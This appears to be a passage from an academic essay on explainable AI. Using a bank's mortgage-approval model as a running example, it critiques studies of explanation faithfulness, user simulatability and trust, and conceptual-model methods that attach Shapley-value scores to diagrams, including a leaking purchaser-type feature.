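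The step in income at 75 thousand dollars is a fair test of this defence. The wide surrogate replaced the step with a slope of 0.18 per 10 thousand. The slope is a harmless idealisation for a loan officer who wants to know whether the system favours higher earners in this range. It gets the direction right and is easy to remember. But it gives the wrong answer to an applicant on 80 thousand who wonders whether to wait for a pay rise. Whether the same falsehood is harmless therefore depends on whether it affects the answer to the question someone is asking.

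Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, and roughly by how much. Applicants who are given a coefficient from a LIME surrogate usually are not told where it holds or how far off it might be. The comparison with science would be much more convincing if the bank reported how closely the surrogate matched the system, and over which incomes.

Idealisation cannot justify every inaccurate explanation, because an idealised model still has to depend on its target in some way. In the 2018 tests, the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same after the network had lost everything it had learned, so they could hardly have been simplifications of what it had learned.

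### The link between the model and the world

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) questions whether opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. Sullivan argues that how well a model helps people understand a phenomenon depends mostly on how much evidence connects the two, and calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can contribute to understanding even though nobody can follow its calculations, because a lot of medical knowledge already connects the look of a lesion to the disease. A network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such support, and examining its calculations would not provide any.

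Suppose the bank replaced XGBoost with a points table and found that a short loan term lowers an applicant's score by ten points. Everyone would know exactly what the system does, but not whether people with short terms are worse at repaying or past officers just disliked such loans. The bank couldn't find out from the data, which record whether lenders approved each application in 2020 but not who later repaid. Even a complete and faithful account of this system would only explain how it imitates lenders' decisions. To find out about creditworthiness, the bank would need repayment records, preferably including some for people it would normally have refused.

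Sullivan's argument concerns what people can learn about the world from a model, but the refused applicant is asking about the model's own decision, so faithfulness is no less important for them. Even with strong evidence that the system predicts repayment well, the applicant would not know which feature led to the refusal, or whether that feature was recorded correctly.

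## How can we tell whether a person has understood?

An explanation can be faithful to the bank's system and still mean nothing to the applicant who reads it. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, complain that existing definitions of explainability leave out the question "understandable by whom?". One definition they criticise requires an explanation to be comprehensible to humans, then equates "comprehensible" with "understandable", without specifying which humans.

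By one definition, a good explanation is accurate, uses language that its audience understands, and helps to achieve its purpose. It is accurate if someone could use it to reproduce the model's results, and "language" includes charts and formulas. A model is explainable if someone can create a good explanation of it, so it can be explainable to one audience and not to another. A patient who wants to know why his risk of heart disease is high probably can't read a regression formula without his doctor's help, although many researchers call regression models inherently explainable. Even a statistician probably couldn't read a formula with 10,000 terms. In New Zealand, a handbook for general practitioners presents a heart-risk model as colour-coded charts, in which a doctor and patient can look up a risk band by factors such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. Similarly, a points table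 for mortgages is explainable to a loan officer, but perhaps not to an applicant who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio.

The purpose also determines how to test the explanation. Merry and colleagues imagine judging a structural engineering professor's lectures by exam results, by how many students stay for postgraduate study, or by how many of the students' bridges collapse in the next 50 years. Similarly, the bank's letter works if a refused applicant can tell what to change before reapplying, and its staff training works if loan officers notice the system's mistakes. An explanation could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

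### Asking people what they believe

The most direct method is to ask. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists interviews, thinking aloud, written self-explanations and questionnaires among the ways researchers study users' mental models. Some methods use pictures or objects instead of speech. In a study that Merry and colleagues describe, nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons sorted cards to show the order of tasks in an operation and who was responsible for each. The researchers could then see where members of the same team disagreed.

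The bank could ask its loan officers to rank the system's features by importance and compare their rankings with one based on Shapley values. But an officer could rank loan term correctly while believing that short terms help applicants, when they actually hurt them. An officer also can't use a ranking to express the belief that income matters only for large loans.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, distinguish three faults that such a comparison should detect. The person may lack a relevant piece of knowledge, hold an irrelevant one, or connect the pieces wrongly. A list of features can reveal only missing and irrelevant pieces. To find wrong connections, Schrills and Franke propose asking people for rules with two conditions. The first determines when the rule applies, and the second must then hold for the rule to affect the output. For example, a loan officer might say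 that for loans above $300,000, an income below $75,000 makes refusal more likely. The researcher then counts correct elements, missing elements and correct relations.

In their proposed test, participants study the diagnoses of a mock medical AI whose rules the researchers wrote themselves, so participants' answers can be checked against those rules. The bank can't do this for its XGBoost system, because nobody can reduce hundreds of trees to a short list of rules without losing accuracy. It could still compare the rules officers think the system follows before and after an explanation, to see which beliefs changed. People who choose rules from a menu may also pick ones they had never thought of, since asking about a mental model can alter it.

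### Does more explanation produce a better mental model?

Kulesza and colleagues scored people's statements in this way to test whether soundness or completeness matters more. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a prototype recommender had chosen for them. They had explanations of the recommender on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the system had picked it. The recommender chose songs with 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation showed a sample of these trees, a less sound one showed a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. More complete explanations included more of the similar listeners whose tastes the system had used, and the most complete added a flow chart of the whole process. Each person's score was the number of correct statements minus the number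 of incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

Kulesza and colleagues found that the group whose explanations were both most sound and most complete had three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. The researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom. People with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly, and the researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. However, people with complete but unsound explanations trusted them least. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness.

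With about four people in each group, one or two unusually able participants could have produced this pattern. The scoring also favoured completeness, because people who had seen the flow chart could earn points by repeating it. A more robust finding is that every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, despite having a full list of its features. Applicants may similarly assume that the bank considered their work history, even if the letter lists every feature and omits work history.

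More recent work suggests that how detail is presented matters as much as its amount. In the user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who received a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who received a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in much more, and reported about as much mental effort as the summary groups. This may help explain the earlier result, since people in the music study had up to two hours and could read the paper sheets in any order.

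### Asking people to predict the system

People can describe a system well and still be unable to use what they know. Many researchers therefore measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs on new cases. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, a loan officer might see a refused application and predict whether the system would approve it if the loan were $50,000 smaller, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know.

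Raw scores on these tests can be misleading. If the bank's system approves 84% of applications, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 84% of the time, even if they know nothing about the system. Knowledge of lending can also be mistaken for knowledge of the system. If the system agrees with lenders' past decisions in 90% of cases, an experienced officer who could tell exactly what those lenders had decided would predict the system correctly 90% of the time without knowing how it works.

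Hase and Bansal remove both advantages by balancing the cases. In the mortgage example, a quarter of the test cases would be applications that both the system and the lender approved, a quarter ones that both refused, and a quarter each of the two kinds of disagreement. Compare these two people with an officer who has some real knowledge of the system and recognises 80% of its approvals and 75% of its refusals, whether or not the lender agreed:

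| Strategy | Score on ordinary cases | Score on balanced cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "approve" | 84% | 50% |
| Guess what the lender decided | 90% | 50% |
| Use partial knowledge of the system | 79% | 78% |

On ordinary cases, the only person who knows anything about the system scores lowest. Balancing the test cases corrects this, but the balanced score no longer measures how often the officer will be right on a normal day, because half of the test cases are disagreements, which make up only a tenth of real applications.

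A fair test also needs a control without explanations, because people learn a lot from examples alone. In Hase and Bansal's study, people who had seen only inputs and outputs correctly predicted about 63% of a model's outputs on text and 71% on tables of data. If a developer reported that people scored 75% after reading the explanations, most of that score might not be due to the explanations. Hase and Bansal also kept the explained cases separate from the forward test cases, because some explanations give away the answer, as LIME does by displaying a predicted probability.

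### Which explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a neural network would classify movie reviews, and others whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. LIME showed feature weights, and Anchor showed a rule that was usually enough to determine the output. The Prototype method showed a similar known case, and the Decision Boundary method showed step-by-step edits that would flip the output. The fifth method combined the other four.

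In the forward test, people studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. Across more than 2,100 responses, only two methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points on the income data, and Prototype raised it by about 10 points on counterfactual tests, each give or take 9. The combined explanations had no clear effect, although they contained information from all the other methods.

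Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, and about one would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance if no method worked. They attribute any gain between the rounds to the explanations, but people were also seeing the examples for the second time. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much a second look helps. The study gives good reason to doubt that explanations usually help people predict a model, but most of its estimates are too imprecise to show that a particular method fails.

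In one of their failed examples, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and people couldn't use it to predict the new rating. The rule gave a sufficient condition for a positive rating, but people needed to know what the rating depended on. Similarly, someone earning 80 thousand couldn't predict their own result from a mortgage letter stating that "applicants with incomes above 150 thousand are approved".

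*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a recent survey of user studies that often found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance. It also describes an experiment in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with simply showing them the AI's confidence. That comparison is demanding but fair, since a confidence score is much easier to provide than an explanation.

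### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now test a language model in place of a person. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a description of the task and examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then has it predict the other model's outputs on new cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in model with explanations and another without, and compares their accuracy.

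These tests can fail for the same reasons as tests on people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A language model that knows enough about lending could predict the bank's decisions from the application alone, as the experienced officer could. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the stand-in also receives explanations for the test cases. Hase and Bansal avoided this because those explanations might give away the answer. Even a fair test of a language model would not show what an untrained applicant can follow. It would be safer to test both people and language models, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does for explanations that language models give of themselves.

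### Knowing when the system is wrong

A loan officer who works with the system every day needs to know when to overrule it, but may not need to predict its output, which is already on the screen. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn when to overrule an AI. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also ignore Marvin and have the answer computed, which earned nothing. At these rates, it pays to accept only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind.

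The workers had to work out for themselves when Marvin was wrong. In one version it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned about those too, made another mistake on a red one, and then worked out that colour was irrelevant. With 25 workers per condition, people generally earned less when Marvin's errors took a more complicated rule to describe, or when the objects had more features. When Marvin was sometimes wrong both about objects that fit the rule and about objects that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% and improved little over time. People can therefore work well with one system and badly with another that is equally accurate.

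These results probably overstate how well people can learn. Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove careless answers, but some of those workers may have tried and failed. Marvin's workers also found out immediately whether each decision was right. A loan officer gets much worse feedback, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. And when the bank retrains the system, the system may start making mistakes where it previously made none. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that, for this reason, an update can make an AI more accurate and still reduce the team's performance.

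*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a system works are better at noticing its mistakes. The study had 1,250 participants, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a formula with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Others were told that the model used two or eight features but could not see the formula. A final group had no model. The predicted prices were the same in all the groups with a model, so only the presentation differed.

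People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted a price that was much too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000, stayed closer to this price than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave nearly the same results.

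The published version of the study reports two further experiments that suggest why. In one, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the other, the formula did harm again, except when people saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The bank could fix this fairly easily by asking officers to form their own opinion before they see the system's output, and by flagging applications unlike those in the training data. Both measures might help officers catch the system's errors more than a formula would, although neither would explain how the system works.

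### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of their own understanding, so asking them whether they understood is less reliable than these tests, though much easier. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out in detail how the devices work, and then to rate themselves again. The ratings fell, because trying to explain showed people how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion arises partly because people can see many of a device's parts when it is in front of them, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

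A chart of feature attributions may have a similar effect, even on professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 people who worked in machine learning an income dataset, a trained model, and one of two popular explanation tools. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as happens when someone fills in missing values with the average, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

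On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearrangement lowered their confidence in the model but not their confidence that the explanations were reasonable. Across all versions, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy.

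Kaur and colleagues show that experienced people can feel confident about explanations they have misread. They did not directly test the illusion, because they did not ask people to rate themselves again after trying to explain the charts. The choice of tool also matters. People who used generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve, read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP.

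Hase and Bansal compared feelings with performance more directly. People rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did", and then predicted the model's output for an altered case. If they rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, their chance of predicting correctly changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be weakly related to performance, but not strongly enough to replace a test. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, though they did not clearly improve predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by contrast, takes it as established that simulatability correlates with people's ratings of usefulness. Both could be true if better methods get higher ratings on average but a single rating is a poor guide to whether that person has understood that case.

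Low ratings are just as hard to interpret. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people made loan decisions with different kinds of help from an AI. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse the AI's recommendation, reported understanding the explanations less well than those who saw feature-based ones. These ratings alone don't justify a bank sending applicants feature attributions. Applicants can't reliably work out from attributions what to change, and people may find them easier partly because they don't notice what is missing. In the study of training data explanations, too, people preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them. Before choosing a format, the bank should check whether applicants who have read the letter can pick out which of several changes would get them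 approved.

### Is prediction the same as understanding?

One could object that prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. People can make good predictions from a false theory, as Kempton's informants did when they treated the thermostat like a gas pedal and correctly expected a lower setting to burn less fuel. People can also understand a system without being able to predict its output. The engineer who built the bank's system could explain how gradient-boosted trees work and why the bank chose these features, but could not add up hundreds of trees in their head to predict a decision. In a related point about neural networks, *What is Interpretability?* argues that greater complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable on the main philosophical accounts of explanation.

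Both halves of the objection are right about a single prediction score. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) suggests answering it by treating understanding as a set of human abilities. Predicting the output is one of them, along with others such as noticing mistakes or telling an applicant what to change. The engineer has some of these abilities and the loan officer has others. Together with Merry and colleagues' definition, this makes the question specific enough for the bank to answer, because the purpose of an explanation determines which abilities to test. The bank must test them separately because, in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at correcting it.

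A false theory that predicts well is harder to detect. As Schrills and Franke point out, researchers cannot tell from the number of correct predictions which belief caused the wrong ones. But a researcher who first asks what the person believes can choose cases where that belief predicts a different decision from the one the system makes. Suppose the loan officer thinks the system penalises short loan terms, when in fact it refuses people whose yearly repayments would be high for their income. Shorter terms mean higher repayments, so both rules lead to the same decision on most applications, and the officer could predict well for years. The bank could test the officer's belief with a small, short-term loan whose repayments are easily affordable. If the officer predicts a refusal and the system approves the loan, the bank has found the mistaken belief and knows what to explain.

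## How can a shared conceptual model connect people with a machine learning model?

Testing one loan officer at a time can reveal mistaken beliefs about the mortgage system, but the bank's other officers, analysts and auditors may each be mistaken in a different way. A shared diagram could help if it showed what the trained system does. The bank's diagram of applicants, loans and decisions does not show this. Between 2020 and 2023, information systems researchers including Roman Lukyanenko, Arturo Castellanos, Monica Tremblay, Wolfgang Maass and Veda Storey proposed four methods for adding this information. All four start from a system that is already trained, unlike methods that train a network to use human concepts from the beginning.

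Castellanos, Castillo and colleagues make the general case for using such diagrams in *Conceptual Models for ML*. A training algorithm learns only from its data, whereas a conceptual model can supply facts that people already agree on, such as that all birds are animals. The researchers also expect diagrams to make data preparation easier to repeat and audit. The paper proposes these benefits but reports no experiment.

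### Writing the weights on the diagram

The first method, Superimposition, dates from 2020. Maass and colleagues describe an analyst matching each feature to an attribute in the diagram, then writing the feature's weight beside it or highlighting the attributes that matter most. For the two-parameter scoring rule, the analyst would write 0.05 next to income in the *Applicant* box and −0.01 next to the amount in the *Loan* box. Someone who knows the diagram can then see which parts of lending the system uses and question a large weight in an unexpected place.

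The weights are easy to misread, though. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that features with relatively small weights contribute little to the outcome, but this holds only if the features are on comparable scales. The 0.05 applies to income in thousands of dollars. If the bank recorded income in dollars, the weight would be 0.00005 and income would look irrelevant, although every applicant would get the same score. XGBoost is also harder to interpret this way, because a sum of hundreds of trees has no single weight for income.

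Superimposition also scores only individual attributes. An officer who wants to know whether the applicant matters more than the loan has to add up the numbers in each box, and the lines between the boxes have no scores. Maass and colleagues designed the next two methods to fill these gaps.

### From features to concepts

*ConceptSuperimposition* and the Model Embedding Method, both from 2022, replace weights with Shapley values, which exist for any trained system. The two methods are nearly the same:

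1. Calculate the Shapley value of every feature for the outcome of interest.
2. Average each feature's contributions over all applicants, and rescale the averages so that features can be compared.
3. Add up the averages of the features that belong to each concept. The sum is the concept contribution.
4. Write the concept contributions on the diagram and compare them with what the experts expected.

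The Model Embedding Method expresses the second and third steps in two formulas. In slightly simplified notation, they are

*g*ᶜ = Φ ∘ *x*ᶜ

κ(*c*, *O*) = (1/|*O*|) Σ *ḡ*ⱼₒ

Φ is the list of Shapley values, and *x*ᶜ is the list of feature values with a zero for every feature outside concept *c*. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. In the second formula, *ḡ*ⱼₒ is the rescaled average contribution of feature *j* to outcome *o*. The sum runs over all features in concept *c* and all outcomes in concept *O*, and |*O*| is the number of those outcomes.

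*ConceptSuperimposition* divides by a different weight, but its mortgage example uses one outcome per concept and its published scores are plain sums. For instance, three attributes of the loan application help predict the loan amount: product type (1.742), origination charges (0.868) and loan type (0.567). The contribution of *Loan application* to *Loan* is their sum, 3.177.

That score doesn't describe the system that approves mortgages. Maass and colleagues score the lines between boxes by training additional models, such as one that predicts the loan amount from everything else. Only the scores for *Decision* come from the model that predicts decisions. The rest describe patterns in the data, which may interest the bank's analysts but don't show an officer why the system refused someone. The scores also can't show what kind of relation a line represents, such as whether an applicant may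 hold several loans.

### The mortgage study

Both 2022 papers use the public mortgage records, with about 3.5 million applications. Lenders approved 83.56% of them. After preparation for the Model Embedding Method, the data had 52 features, with 20 in *Applicant*, 18 in *Loan application* and 14 in *Loan*. An XGBoost model predicted the lenders' decisions with an accuracy of 0.994 (0.995 in the other paper). The Model Embedding Method then gave these concept contributions:

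| Contribution to | From *Applicant* | From *Loan application* | From *Loan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision* | −0.11 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| *Applicant* | – | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| *Loan application* | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |
| *Loan* | 0.04 | −0.04 | – |

The contribution of *Loan application* to *Loan* is −0.04 here, compared with 3.177 in the other paper. The papers select and rescale features differently, so their scores need not match. But the largest score in one study is close to zero in the other, even though both use the same records and the same type of classifier. An analyst deciding whether to draw a thick line between these two boxes would reach opposite conclusions with the two methods.

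*ConceptSuperimposition* also supports adding a line from *Loan* to *Applicant*, which the original diagram lacked. In its example, the outcome that stands for *Applicant* is a column called purchaser type, which records who bought the loan from the lender. The added line therefore shows that details of a loan help predict who buys it, but shows nothing about the applicant.

For the decision itself, the Model Embedding Method showed that *Applicant* and *Loan application* were inconsistent, meaning that some of their features contributed positively and others negatively. Two columns, purchaser_type_0 and property_value, were strongly negative while the others in their concepts were positive. Maass and colleagues moved both into a new concept called *Context* and recalculated the scores. The inconsistencies disappeared, and the researchers concluded that the revised diagram was properly aligned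 with the trained model.

It is hard to tell what a loan officer should learn from the result. In one passage, *Loan application* contributes positively to the decision and *Loan* negatively, but a later passage reverses the signs. The paper reports that the feature contributions behind the 0.40 in the table are all negative, although negative numbers can't add up to a positive one. These may just be slips in a short paper, but someone using the diagram to understand the system needs the correct signs.

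### A column that gave away the answer

The study's useful discovery was that purchaser_type_0 had a correlation of −0.76 with the decision. Maass and colleagues call it a leaking feature, meaning it carries information about the answer that the system should not have when it makes a prediction. They report that code 0 stands for an unknown value.

The official definition is different and explains the leak better. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, tells lenders to record in this field what kind of organisation bought the loan from them in the same calendar year. Code 1 is Fannie Mae, code 3 is Freddie Mac, and code 0 is "Not applicable". A refused application never becomes a loan that can be sold, so its code is 0. Any other code means the lender made the loan. The correlation isn't a perfect −1 because loans the lender keeps also get code 0.

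If every refused application has code 0, the reported approval rate and correlation imply that about 11% of approved ones have it too. The rule "approved unless the code is 0" would then be right for about 91% of applications without using any information about the applicant, the loan or the house.

This leak makes the model's accuracy of 0.994 much less impressive. It cannot explain that accuracy alone, so other columns probably leak as well, and origination charges are a likely example. The CFPB defines them as the charges that the borrower pays at or before closing, and a refused application never reaches closing. If this field is usually empty for refused applications, the training algorithm can learn that an empty field means refusal.

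A bank that deployed this system would quickly notice a problem, because the system would lean towards refusing every new applicant. They would all have code 0, since nobody can have bought a loan that hasn't been made yet.

The Model Embedding Method helped find the leak, although it does not check for leaks. It flagged the column because the sign of its score differed from those of its neighbours. A column with 1 for sold loans and 0 for all others would carry the same information, but because the formula multiplies by the feature's value, its score would probably be positive like its neighbours' and the method would not flag it. An ordinary list of features by importance would probably have exposed either column, because a contribution of −0.52 from a feature called purchaser type should make an analyst curious.

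A more careful diagram could have prevented the problem. In *ConceptSuperimposition*, purchaser type is an attribute of the applicant, presumably because "purchaser" sounds like the person buying the house. An analyst who had read the CFPB's definition would have drawn a separate box for the sale of the loan and seen that it happens after the decision. The bank could check when it learns each attribute and exclude any it learns after the decision. This check needs no Shapley values and would also exclude the origination charges.

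Developers who find a leak would normally delete the column and retrain, but the revised diagram keeps purchaser_type_0 and property_value together in *Context*. The two have little in common except their sign. A property's value is a legitimate reason for a lending decision, and the lender knows it before deciding.

### Splitting concepts whose features disagree

The Conceptual Alignment Method (2023) turns this kind of regrouping into a repeated procedure. The designers start with a diagram in which every feature matches one attribute. They calculate the feature contributions and the concept contributions, which are now averages instead of sums. They then look for concepts that contain both clearly positive and clearly negative features, which Maass and colleagues call multimodal. The method ignores contributions below a threshold and separates the remaining features by sign. The larger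 group stays in the original concept and the smaller one becomes a new concept. The designers repeat this until another round would increase the number of multimodal concepts. They may also change the trained model between rounds, so in principle both models can be adjusted to fit each other better.

Maass and colleagues tried the method on hospital costs. They trained a model to predict the total cost of a stay, using 1% of the records from 2.3 million hospital stays in New York State in 2017. With the help of experts, they sorted the features into *Hospital*, *Patient*, *Admission* and *Illness*.

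*Illness* had 12 features and a concept contribution of −0.0138, which suggests that a patient's illness hardly affects the cost of treating it. This odd result occurred because two features cancelled each other out. The code for the diagnosis-related group contributed 0.97, and the code for the major diagnostic category contributed −1.0. The other ten contributions were all between −0.10 and 0.06. Averaging the absolute values of the 12 contributions gives 0.19 instead.

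Maass and colleagues also saw this cancellation as a problem, so their method splits concepts. After three rounds, it had produced three new ones, c1, c2 and c3. c3 contains the diagnostic category, the severity of the illness, a description of the procedure, and whether the case was medical or surgical. The researchers chose to put two of these features in c3 because they had similar meanings, although the algorithm could have created another concept. They call the final diagram "a valid proxy" for the machine learning model.

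This goes well beyond the evidence. The diagram contains only an average score for each concept, so nobody could use it to predict what a particular stay will cost. The study also did not test whether someone with the diagram could predict anything else about the model.

### Why signed averages mislead

Splitting concepts deals only with contributions that cancel between features. Contributions can also cancel within a single feature, because patients with different values for that feature get contributions with opposite signs.

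Suppose a cost model adds $2,000 if a feature is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and half the patients have each value. The average effect is $1,000, so the Shapley value, in thousands of dollars, is +1 for patients with a 1 and −1 for those with a 0. The table compares three ways to average these contributions. The last two rows multiply each Shapley value by the feature's standardised value, which is −1 for the lower code and +1 for the higher one. This is roughly what the 2022 formula does if analysts apply it to each case separately.

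| Contribution | First group (coded 0) | Second group (coded 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Size of the Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value × standardised value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same product, with the codes swapped | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Conceptual Alignment Method uses the average in the first row. It is zero here although the feature changes every patient's predicted cost. For a linear model, this average is always zero when the same patients serve as the baseline, regardless of the feature's weight or how many patients have each value. More complicated models can have a nonzero average, but an average near zero still doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

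This undermines one of the study's conclusions. Maass and colleagues report that a patient's gender, ethnicity and zip code neither raise nor lower the total cost, and take this as a hopeful sign about bias. Their model may ignore these features, but the averages can't show that it does. Two control columns, which had the same value for every patient, had contributions of zero, as expected. But a feature that raises costs for half the patients and lowers them for the rest could get the same score.

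In the mortgage records, lenders approved 85.33% of White applicants and 71.51% of Black applicants, who made up 6.15% of all applicants. If a system lowered the probability of approval by 14 percentage points for every Black applicant and made no other use of race, the Shapley value for race would be about −13 points for each Black applicant and +0.9 points for everyone else. The average of these values would be exactly zero. The average of their absolute values would be only 1.6 points, because most applicants belong to the group with the small contribution. To detect this penalty, an auditor would need to examine the contributions for Black applicants separately, or change the recorded race on some applications and see whether the system's output changes.

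The last two rows of the table show a different problem. Multiplying by the feature's value makes a positive average indicate that higher values raise the output. This is informative for income, but for a diagnosis code, "higher" depends only on how someone numbered the diseases, and reversing the numbers reverses the sign. The hospital study avoids this by leaving out the multiplication, so reversing the codes would not normally change its averages. But then the signs don't indicate direction, so the −1.0 for the diagnostic category doesn't mean that higher codes, or any particular diseases, make a stay cheaper.

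It isn't clear what the −1.0 and 0.97 mean. Each patient's contributions add up to the difference between that patient's predicted cost and the average prediction. If the averages cover the same patients as the baseline, these differences average to zero, so the average contributions of all features must also add up to zero. Positive averages must then balance any large negative one. The study also divides every average by the one largest in magnitude, which becomes 1 or −1 whatever its original size. The published tables do not give the unscaled averages, so the −1.0 could represent $5 or $5,000.

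Concept contributions can still be useful for a single case. If income raised one applicant's approval probability by 0.3 and existing debts lowered it by 0.1, the bank could accurately report that the applicant's finances added 0.2 compared with its baseline. To summarise all applicants, it could average the absolute values of their combined contributions. Income and debts would still offset each other within a case, as they do in the prediction, but positive and negative contributions from different applicants would no longer cancel out.

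### When the diagram fits the system too well

Even with better averages, splitting a concept because its features have different signs would often make the diagram worse. Income and existing debts usually have opposite effects on a mortgage decision, but both describe the applicant. If the bank applied the rule strictly, it would have one box for applicants' advantages and another for their disadvantages. Nobody at the bank thinks about customers this way, and the boxes would change if an analyst replaced "debts" with "income left after debts".

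The hospital diagram has this defect. The diagnosis-related group stays in *Illness*, while its broader diagnostic category is in c3. c2 combines age group, race, one of the payment types and where the patient went after discharge. All four contributions in c2 are smaller than 0.011, far below the study's threshold of 0.05, so even the trained model gives little reason to group them.

The hospital data also contain most diagnosis codes twice, as a number and as a numbered description. The code for the diagnosis-related group scored 0.97 and its description only 0.03. Because the two columns carry much the same information, their scores could swap after retraining. The designers would then have to redraw their diagram, even though the illnesses it describes had not changed.

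The underlying problem is that these methods use one diagram to describe both lending and the trained system. The bank could keep the lending diagram fixed and show the system's scores on a removable layer, as Superimposition did in 2020. If the scores looked strange, the analysts could investigate without changing the diagram. They should revise it only when they learn something new about lending, such as that purchaser type isn't an attribute of the applicant.

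Maass and colleagues accept that a mismatch may mean the diagram misrepresents the domain, or that the trained model does something unintended or has found something new. But the splitting rule changes the diagram in all of these cases. In the mortgage study, the trained model needed to change, and moving the leaking column to *Context* removed the warning without fixing the leak.

### Do people understand the system better?

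These methods are meant to help people understand a trained system, but the 2022 papers contain only plans to test whether they do. Maass and colleagues describe a possible experiment about a system that screens job applicants. One group would see a regression formula and a list of features ranked by importance. The other would see the formula with a diagram from the Model Embedding Method. Both would then do tasks that test their understanding and fill in a questionnaire about how transparent the model seemed. The 2023 paper reports no user study either, and no results of the planned experiment appear to have been published.

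The experiment would be worth doing, with some changes. If the group with the diagram did better, sorting features under headings might explain the improvement, and the concept contributions might add nothing. To test this, a third group could see the same headings without scores. The tasks should matter more than the questionnaire, because professionals in earlier studies felt confident about charts they had misread. The researchers could also leave purchaser type in the data and count how many people in each group notice that something is wrong.

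### Diagrams drafted by language models

Experts need a lot of time to draw conceptual models, which may be one reason machine learning teams rarely use them. Language models can now produce a first draft. According to *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could turn a written description into a diagram without human help, and Siala and Lano produced diagrams from Java and Python code.

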